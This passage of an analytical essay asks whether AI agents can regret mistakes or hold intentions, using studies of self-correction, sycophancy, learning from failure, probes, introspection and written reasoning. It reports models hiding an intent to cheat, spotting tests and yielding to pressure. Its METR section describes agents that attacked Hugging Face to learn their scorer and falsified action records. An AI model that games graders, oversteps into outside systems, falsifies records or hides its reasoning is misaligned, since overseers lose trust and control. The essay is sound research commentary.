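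The 2% is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, so it doesn't measure how often the models repaired their errors. If 95 of a model's first 100 answers are right and it repairs two of the others, it has repaired 40% of its errors. Confirming an answer also serves a purpose. An accountant who adds up a column twice is checking her work, even though she usually gets the same total. However, the models reflected more often on easy problems than on hard ones, which looks less like sensible checking, although they did work for longer on the hard ones before giving a first answer.

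Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on the solutions with the most reflection raised accuracy about four points over training on those with the least. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Reflective text can therefore make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at correcting itself.

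A model that drops one approach partway through and tries another seems closer to a real change of mind. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched for such "aha" moments in more than a million solutions to maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles, mostly produced by small models the researchers had trained. A judging model found a change of approach in about 6% of the solutions. In maths, their smallest model was right in 14% of solutions with such a change and 33% of those without. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when they compared solutions to the same problem. They conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable behaviour, not a way of correcting errors.

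I think this conclusion goes too far. People who have just seen a doctor are less healthy than people who haven't, but doctors don't usually make them ill. Similarly, a model whose attempt is going wrong has more reason to change its approach. Comparing solutions to the same problem doesn't remove this difference, because one attempt may go wrong where another doesn't. To find out whether the change helps, a researcher could stop the model just before it changes its approach, then let it continue many times with the change and many times without it.

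d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did intervene in another way. They had the smallest model attempt the problems again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. In 320,000 pairs of attempts at maths problems, this repaired 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500, and accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. Retrying at random would have produced about as many spoiled answers as repairs, so we can rule it out. But the model repaired about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones. It gained because it had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The instruction made its second attempts better, but there is no sign that the model knew which of its first attempts had failed.

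The gains were largest where the model's probabilities had been most spread out, so its activity contained some information about when to think again. But the researchers' software measured that spread, and the model's spontaneous changes of approach were still not reliably helpful in those cases.

Looking only at final answers can also miss progress. *AhaPro* (2026), which tests models on picture puzzles, reports that a model may reinterpret a clue or rule out an answer that conflicts with the evidence without yet reaching the solution. It also reports that a new answer doesn't always mean better reasoning.

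### Groundless objections

If a user asks "Are you sure?" without giving a reason for doubt, a model that can tell its errors from its successes should keep its right answers and reconsider its wrong ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in 2023 experiments by Philippe Laban and colleagues, ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked this question. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenging short factual answers without giving a reason leads models to abandon right ones, but that neither challenging a model nor asking again corrects wrong ones.

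Other results are more favourable. *PARROT* (2025) describes SycEval, a test in which models changed their answers to maths and medical questions in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. The users in that test offered increasingly forceful rebuttals, which can contain useful arguments, whereas "Are you sure?" gives a model almost no new information.

Giving way to contrary advice can be reasonable. Suppose a model is 70% confident that a city lies at one latitude rather than another, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 50%, because the evidence on each side is equally strong. If it had been 80% confident, its confidence should fall to about 63% and it should keep its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models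 questions and fictional advisers of this kind. The models gave too much weight to contrary advice compared with supporting advice. They were also more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when it could see that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues included a condition in which the model received neither its earlier answer nor any advice, to measure how often its answer changed through chance and small differences in the prompt. Without a control like this, we can't tell how many changes the advice caused.

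Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used an even closer control with eleven recent models. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from a user and asked the model to answer again. In the control, they deleted that line and left everything else the same. Some were arithmetic questions in which a program updates two counters round by round and the model has to say whether one of them ends up above a threshold. These questions have only two possible answers, so every changed answer goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

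Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers, but in different ways. When a user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The gap was 65 points when the user expressed only mild doubt. Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies in the control and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, and these calculations usually led to the right answer. Haiku 4.5 was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one when it met the same opposing opinion. In one case, it had correctly traced a program through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a wrong value.

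Haiku 4.5's reply clearly copied the form of reflection under pressure. Sonnet 4.6's behaviour is harder to dismiss. The control rules out retrying at random, and a model that was just yielding would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 seems to have treated an objection as a reason to check its answer and then acted on the result, as we would want a person to do. Whether the written calculation produced the new answer is a separate question.

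Even Sonnet 4.6's checking had limits. Huang and Zhang replaced its answer with a calculation that contained one error. When users expressed doubt, it corrected the calculation in only 57% or 38% of its replies, depending on the wording. But it abandoned a correct calculation in just 6% or 4%, so it could still tell correct calculations from incorrect ones fairly well.

A model can't check its answer to a moral question by calculation. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged 21 times out of 21 that it was acceptable for someone to clean an open wound with water, but it agreed with a user who said with fair confidence that this was wrong. Models also differ in which kind of pressure sways them. On the moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini changed its verdict far more often in response to an opposing opinion than to mild doubt, while Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. In the reasons-variation test, an experimenter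 who tried only one kind of pressure could therefore easily mistake a model's insensitivity to that kind for good judgement.

Pressure from other models can also change a model's answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who all gave the same wrong answer turned a model's right answers wrong much more than peers who all gave the right answer corrected its wrong ones. Asking the model to reflect before revising didn't reliably help.

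### Carrying a lesson to a new task

When people regret a mistake, we hope they will learn something that applies beyond that mistake. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do. The study used ten models in four simulated environments, which included household tasks and online shopping, and chose tasks that each model had already failed three times. After a failure, the agent drew lessons from the record of what it had done and saved them as memories, a document describing skills or guidance that could be retrieved, depending on the software. The model's weights stayed the same, and nobody told the agent whether it had succeeded. The agent then retried the old tasks and attempted new ones.

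The agents fixed some of their old failures but rarely did better on new tasks, and some did worse. On a simulated discussion forum, the number of new tasks the smallest model completed fell from seven to two out of 27. In the longest test, performance didn't improve steadily over 800 failed household tasks.

Many of the lessons were bad. In one household task, the agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf it tried, left it there and ran out of time looking for the lamp. In the memory it then saved, it praised its exhaustive search for finding the statue. With the same software and similar household tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the cause of a failure in about 39% of its lessons, compared with 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked, performance on new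 tasks stayed at or below its original level in four of five comparisons. These lessons were true but too closely tied to the details of the old tasks.

Choosing tasks that an agent has failed three times makes a lucky retry less likely but doesn't rule it out. An agent with a 10% chance of success at a task will fail it three times in a row about 73% of the time, and it still has a 10% chance on the next attempt. On web tasks, the agents repaired between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failures, which might be no more than luck would produce. Repairs are evidence of learning only if they happen more often than they would without the lesson.

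*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) makes such a comparison, with more encouraging results. Its agents learn lessons by training adapters, small additions to a model's weights. Lessons from easier tasks raised success on harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while two plain attempts at each task produced only 43%. Luck therefore explains little of the gain, provided that the lessons didn't also give the agent more attempts. User pressure doesn't explain it either, because no user was pressing the agent to change its answer.

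The source of a lesson also affects how much it helps. Zhao and colleagues found that agents learned more from their successes than from their failures, perhaps because a success shows how to complete a whole task, while a failure shows only what to avoid. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found instead that lessons from failures worked better overall. They helped most with searching for information, where knowing what not to try saves time, while lessons from successes helped most with carrying out actions. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that agents doing AI research benefited more from lessons they had written themselves than from another model's, though the gains were unstable. A model's own notes may simply suit its particular weaknesses, so this result is not clear evidence that the agents treat the lessons as their own.

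The surrounding software can also do part of the learning. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, describe a program that watches an agent for signs of failure, retrieves a matching lesson and saves a new one only if the agent recovers. The lessons helped with new tasks, but showing the agent all of them at once hurt its performance, because it applied lessons where they weren't needed. Unlike the engineer's rule, Sentry leaves the model to apply the lesson. But Sentry determines when the lesson is relevant, which is a large part of good judgement. If we credit anything with the improvement, it should be the whole system, as List would suggest.

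### What the coding agent learned

The coding agent's later backup is evidence of only a narrow lesson, because the agent made it before another deletion. To test whether it learned anything broader, an experimenter could ask it to overwrite a configuration file or send a message to 5,000 customers. These tasks share no obvious wording with the accident, but they carry the same risk of an action the agent can't undo. She would leave the engineer's rule switched off and run each task many times with and without the record of the accident.

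If the record leads the agent to save a copy of the file and send itself a test message first, but not to take such precautions with a scratch copy, then it has learned to look out for irreversible actions. A single instruction to make backups wouldn't produce that pattern. Someone could then tell the agent, without giving a reason, that the test message was a mistake. An agent that chose its precautions for good reasons might check whether they were necessary, but it shouldn't drop them just because somebody objected.

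Given how poorly lessons from failure carried over in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, I expect many current agents would back up the next table but still overwrite the configuration file without making a copy. Backing up the table would be an adaptive choice, since the agent would be avoiding a loss it had caused before, but we expect much more from a person who says she has learned her lesson.

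## From behaviour to will and intention

Suppose the coding agent copies the configuration file before overwriting it, although nobody told it to. It may have meant to avoid another loss, but several other causes could have produced the same behaviour. To say what it intended, we need evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

### A machine with every reply prepared

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length, perhaps by imagining how an aunt would answer each remark. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as the aunt, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is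 intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Such a machine could also apologise. If told it had deleted a table, it might print "I regret this; I should have made a backup", because a programmer once typed those words. The machine would not have compared what it did with the option of making a backup first.

Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. If a conversation had ten sensible continuations at every word, it could develop in 10^100 ways within a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model has far too few weights to store a reply to everything, so it has to work out most of its replies. But it could have learned a much smaller routine for one kind of situation, such as a routine for handling mistakes in which it apologises, names a precaution and takes it next time.

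### The gaming problem

Language models have had many chances to learn such routines. In their 2023 essay "What Has Feelings?", the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the behavioural markers that scientists use to look for feelings in animals. For example, an injured animal may tend its wound, or give up something it values to get a painkiller. Unlike a crab, a language model has been trained on text about what people count as signs of pain, and its training rewards it for continuing human text convincingly. It can therefore display the markers whether or not it has the feelings. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, though the model needn't be trying to fool anyone.

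They were writing about feelings, but the problem also affects regret and intention. When rats looked back at the restaurant they had skipped, they weren't imitating stories about people who look back. A coding agent that becomes careful after an accident may be continuing a story of that kind. So behaviour that is good evidence of regret in a rat can be poor evidence of it in a language model.

### How much a test can tell us

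We can put this in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the agent regrets its mistakes. Otherwise it is a mimic that has only learned how regretful people talk and behave. After we observe some evidence E, the probability of regret becomes

P(regret | E) = 0.2 × P(E | regret) / [0.2 × P(E | regret) + 0.8 × P(E | mimic)]

| Evidence | How likely if regretful | How likely if a mimic | Probability of regret afterwards |
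|---|---|---|---|
| The agent apologises | 95% | 90% | 0.19 / 0.91 = 21% |
| It passes a demanding test | 80% | 10% | 0.16 / 0.24 = 67% |
| It fails that test | 20% | 90% | 0.04 / 0.76 = 5% |
| It passes after training on similar tests | 80% | 60% | 0.16 / 0.64 = 25% |

The apology is very weak evidence, because a mimic would almost certainly apologise too. The gambling task with preventable and unpreventable losses might be a more demanding test. Passing it is strong evidence only as long as mimics usually fail. If developers train on descriptions of the test, mimics learn to pass it, and passing becomes much weaker evidence.

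Passing a second, equally demanding test would raise the probability of regret from 67% to 94%, provided that a mimic which passed one test would be no more likely to pass the other. That is a large assumption, since one learned routine might get the agent through both. The result also depends on the starting probability, so two people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about how likely regret is. Someone who started at 1% would reach only about 7% after the first test.

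### Is there anything behind the pattern?

This calculation treats regret as a hidden cause of behaviour. Interpretivists think it would be a mistake to treat intentions the same way. On their view, a system has whatever intentions the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it, so having intentions consists only in showing a stable enough pattern of behaviour. Dennett's definition of an intentional system is the best-known version of this view. If the coding agent protected data in unfamiliar tasks and under pressure, even when this hindered its other goals, an interpretivist would see no further question about whether it really intended to.

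Block's machine looks like a counterexample to interpretivism, because it has the pattern but we don't want to attribute any mental states to it. An interpretivist can reply that the pattern lasts only an hour, and that the intentions behind each line are the programmers'. Or she can accept that the machine would have intentions, and argue that our intuitions about such an impossible machine are unreliable.

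Realists and interpretivists about intention disagree less about real agents than one might expect. Imagine two agents that have protected data equally well in every test so far. In one, a single internal state represents the data as worth keeping and guides everything the agent does with it. The other relies on thousands of unrelated rules. A realist, who thinks intentions are something behind the behaviour, will say that only the first agent intends to protect data. An interpretivist will probably expect the rules to fail in some new situation, and if they do, she will also deny that the second agent has this intention. Both therefore have reason to look inside the agents and to test them in more unusual situations. They disagree only about a case in which the rules would work in every possible situation. The realist would still deny that the agent intends to protect data, while the interpretivist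 would say that it does and that having the intention requires nothing more.

The difference is much larger for feelings. Someone who hides severe pain perfectly is still in pain, so people who accept interpretivism for intentions may still reject it for the feeling of regret.

People can also ascribe intentions to something without believing it has them. As Fourie recounts, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues that only individual people literally have intentions, because each has a conscious mind. We may speak as if a company had them, either because it resembles a person in some way or because somebody has declared that we should treat it that way, as the law often does. A court could treat a deletion by an AI agent as intentional in this sense without deciding anything about the agent's mind.

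### Securing the outcome in advance

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention that experimenters can apply. It covers the intention with which an agent acts, meaning the outcomes the agent chose the action to bring about, and not intentions for the future, such as plans in Bratman's sense.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

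In general, an agent that chose action a intended outcome o if there is an alternative action a′ such that

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o guaranteed)

where EU is the expected utility to the agent, or how good it expects the result to be on average. The alternative must also be worse than a when nothing is guaranteed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coding agent values keeping the customer data recoverable at 10 points and the time a backup takes at 2 points, and that deleting the table without a backup is sure to lose the data.

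| Option | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Make a backup first | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Delete at once | 0 |
| Delete at once, with the data recoverable anyway | 10 |
| Delete at once, with the disk filling up anyway | 0 |

If the data were recoverable anyway, deleting at once would be the better option, so the agent's purpose in making the backup is to keep the data recoverable. The backup also fills the disk, but guaranteeing a full disk wouldn't make the agent any more willing to skip the backup, so filling the disk is a side effect.

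Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. Suppose the agent values recoverable data at 3 points and the owner's approval at 3, and making the backup subtracts 1. Making the backup is then worth 5. Deleting at once is worth 3 if we guarantee either outcome alone and 6 if we guarantee both. Ward and colleagues would say the agent intended both. Their full definition uses the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that would make the alternative as good, which excludes side effects.

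An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues borrow the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. The coding agent's first deletion was similar. The agent intended to delete the table but not the customer records, because it didn't know the table contained them.

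### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We usually can't look up an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice after every possible change to its situation and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains.

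CoinRun, a video game in which players run past obstacles to reach a coin, illustrates the idea. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and another on levels where its position varied. When the coin was at the end, both agents ran there and got it. The first agent still ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for running there. The second agent stopped heading for the end, which suggests that it had been after the coin.

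Ward and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 therefore intended its earlier answer to get an ambulance there.

They also describe a case where the test gives the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More probably, the extra sentence alerted it to what it was translating.

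This is a serious problem when testing language models, because an experimenter normally secures an outcome by adding words, and the words can have effects of their own. To test the coding agent, she could tell it that the server already keeps a complete copy of every table. If it then stops making backups, it was probably making them to keep the data recoverable. But she also needs a control in which she adds an equally reassuring sentence about something irrelevant, such as the server's cooling system. If the agent keeps making backups despite being told about the copy, it may not believe her, or it may be acting out of habit or seeking approval.

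Very simple systems can also have intentions in the behavioural sense. A thermostat counts as intending to warm the room because it leaves the heating off when the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent.

An intention also does not amount to a will of one's own. Frankfurt's unwilling addict might leave the drug alone if his craving would stop without it, so he takes it intending to stop the craving. But he wishes a different desire moved him. Even if the coding agent passed the test perfectly, it could still be a wanton.

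### Probing for beliefs

If intentions depend on beliefs, it would help to read an agent's beliefs directly. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two kinds of probe designed to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. One kind was a classifier trained on statements labelled true or false, and they found that it generalised badly to sentences containing "not". A probe that had found the model's beliefs should work on those sentences too, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France disbelieves that it isn't.

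The other kind needs no labels. It looks for a feature of the activations that behaves like a probability, so that for any statement s

P(s) + P(not s) = 1

Levinstein and Herrmann object that properties other than truth also fit this pattern. If most people believe a statement, most people disbelieve its negation, so a probe could satisfy the equation by detecting popular opinion.

As List notes, they still think models may well have beliefs. But these beliefs are hard to identify, and a model may not reveal them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a way to read out knowledge that a model won't reveal, but reports that developers can train a model to evade it. It advises auditors to combine the readout with other checks.

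A probe could still help explain why the agent deleted the table. A researcher could look for an internal state that distinguishes tables in use from abandoned ones, and test it on misleading cases, such as a busy table called "old_copy". If the state marked the customer table as abandoned just before the deletion, that would support the agent's claim that it made an honest mistake. The support would be stronger if steering the state towards "in use" made the agent leave the table alone. Without that evidence, the probe might have found information that the agent never used.

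### Asking the agent what it meant

We normally find out what people intended by asking them. This works for a language model only if its answer is connected to the state that produced the action.

In experiments published in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the most favourable settings, the best-performing models detected and named the concept in about 20% of attempts. They almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing. When a model succeeded, it couldn't have learned about the injection by rereading its text, because the text contained no trace of it.

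Another of his experiments concerned intention more directly. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and explain why it had chosen it.

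So a model's claim that it meant to say something can depend on an earlier internal state, and not only on what sounds plausible. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case. An experimenter had planted both the word and the apparent intention, and the model accepted responsibility for them. People can make similar mistakes about their own reasons, which is why we check their explanations against what they do.

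Less favourable results also appeared in 2025. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models for judgements about grammar and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a similar model's. If a model had special access to its own workings, we would expect its answers to predict its own probabilities better. Current models therefore seem able to introspect in some cases, but not reliably, and we have no good reason to assume that "I wanted to avoid another loss" is one of the reliable reports.

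### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they act, so we can look for their reasons there without asking, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how complete it is by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

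Leaving out a cause is different from inventing one, though, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing much. An agent that plans a long project has to keep track of what it is doing, and it often follows the plan it writes down. We can test whether it does by changing the plan and letting the agent continue. If the coding agent has written "the owner may need this table, so I will copy it first", an experimenter could replace the reason with "nobody needs this table" and see whether the agent still copies it.

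Written reasoning is also easier to trust if developers haven't trained the model to make it look good. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often went on cheating.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same problem arose in research on blackmail in Claude.

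This limits every experiment on the coding agent. An agent that makes backups only when it suspects a test will pass tests of both regret and intention. Securing the outcome won't expose it, because the agent may also respond to that in the way it thinks the tester wants. Records of what agents do during long tasks that nobody staged to measure their motives avoid some of these problems.

### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

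Investigators had to work from such records after agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) tries to establish why the agents did this. Two members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 in the attack.

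METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work, rather than by finding the answers to their tasks. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they hoped to learn how to make the scorer pass them anyway.

The evidence for this is mostly the reasoning the agents wrote down. METR used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. Since nearly all the agents had both, the model also judged which was the main motive, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent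 could want a transcript for what it revealed about the scorer.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), describes the finding as being about the reasons for joining that appear in the agents' written reasoning. This is more exact than calling those reasons motives, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what led it to act.

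The agents' behaviour gives the attribution some independent support. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. To explain this, we have to mention what the agents took to be true, and List would count that need as evidence that they had beliefs and acted on them.

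METR is more confident about what the agents knew, having found strong evidence that they often recognised they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another decided not to take part. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, many of the agents were receptive to a reason against the attack, but few reacted to it.

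METR describes several weaknesses in the inquiry. The investigators could read only a small part of the transcripts, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and they had no time to inspect its labels for the 100 agents in detail. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators. The agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious instances. They showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, which METR thinks may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

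A test of the kind Ward and colleagues propose would have been more direct. The investigators could have put fresh copies of the main model in the same situation, told some of them exactly how the scorer worked and seen whether those copies still joined the attack. But OpenAI had deactivated that model, and METR couldn't query it. Activity against Hugging Face did fall after the agents had found little of use about the scorer, which is something like a natural experiment. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to their finding so little.

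Some agents also described themselves as altruistic when they risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. The risks were real, though a mimic could have picked up the word "altruistic" from human text. One researcher suggested the agents had learned to help one another in training. A compatibilist needn't think this makes the motive less real, but whether it was the agents' own remains open.

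METR's conclusion about the scorer is therefore reasonable to act on, and a developer who wants to prevent another attack should take it seriously. The conclusion is about what the agents were trying to achieve, and METR doesn't claim that they were conscious or deserved blame.

### What each test would show

An investigator who wanted to know why the coding agent now makes backups could combine several kinds of evidence.

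| Test | What a positive result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the agent of errors it did and didn't make | Its apologies depend on real errors | Whether it cares about them |
| Vary the reasons, then only the wording | Its choices depend on reasons | Whether the motive is its own |
| Tell it that the data is already safe | It made backups to keep the data safe | Whether it wants to be moved by that aim |
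| Give it unfamiliar tasks with the same risk | It isn't just repeating a familiar routine | Whether it has learned a broader routine from human text |
| Probe for a belief that the table is unused | Its activations carry that information | Whether the agent uses the information |
| Steer that state and watch the deletion | The state can affect what it does | How much the state matters in normal use |
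| Plant a state and ask the agent to report it | Some of its reports depend on its internal states | Whether its report of regret is one of them |
| Change its written reasons and let it continue | Those reasons influence its actions | Which causes it didn't write down |
| Study its records from ordinary work | It behaves the same way when nobody has staged a test | Which of several motives was decisive |
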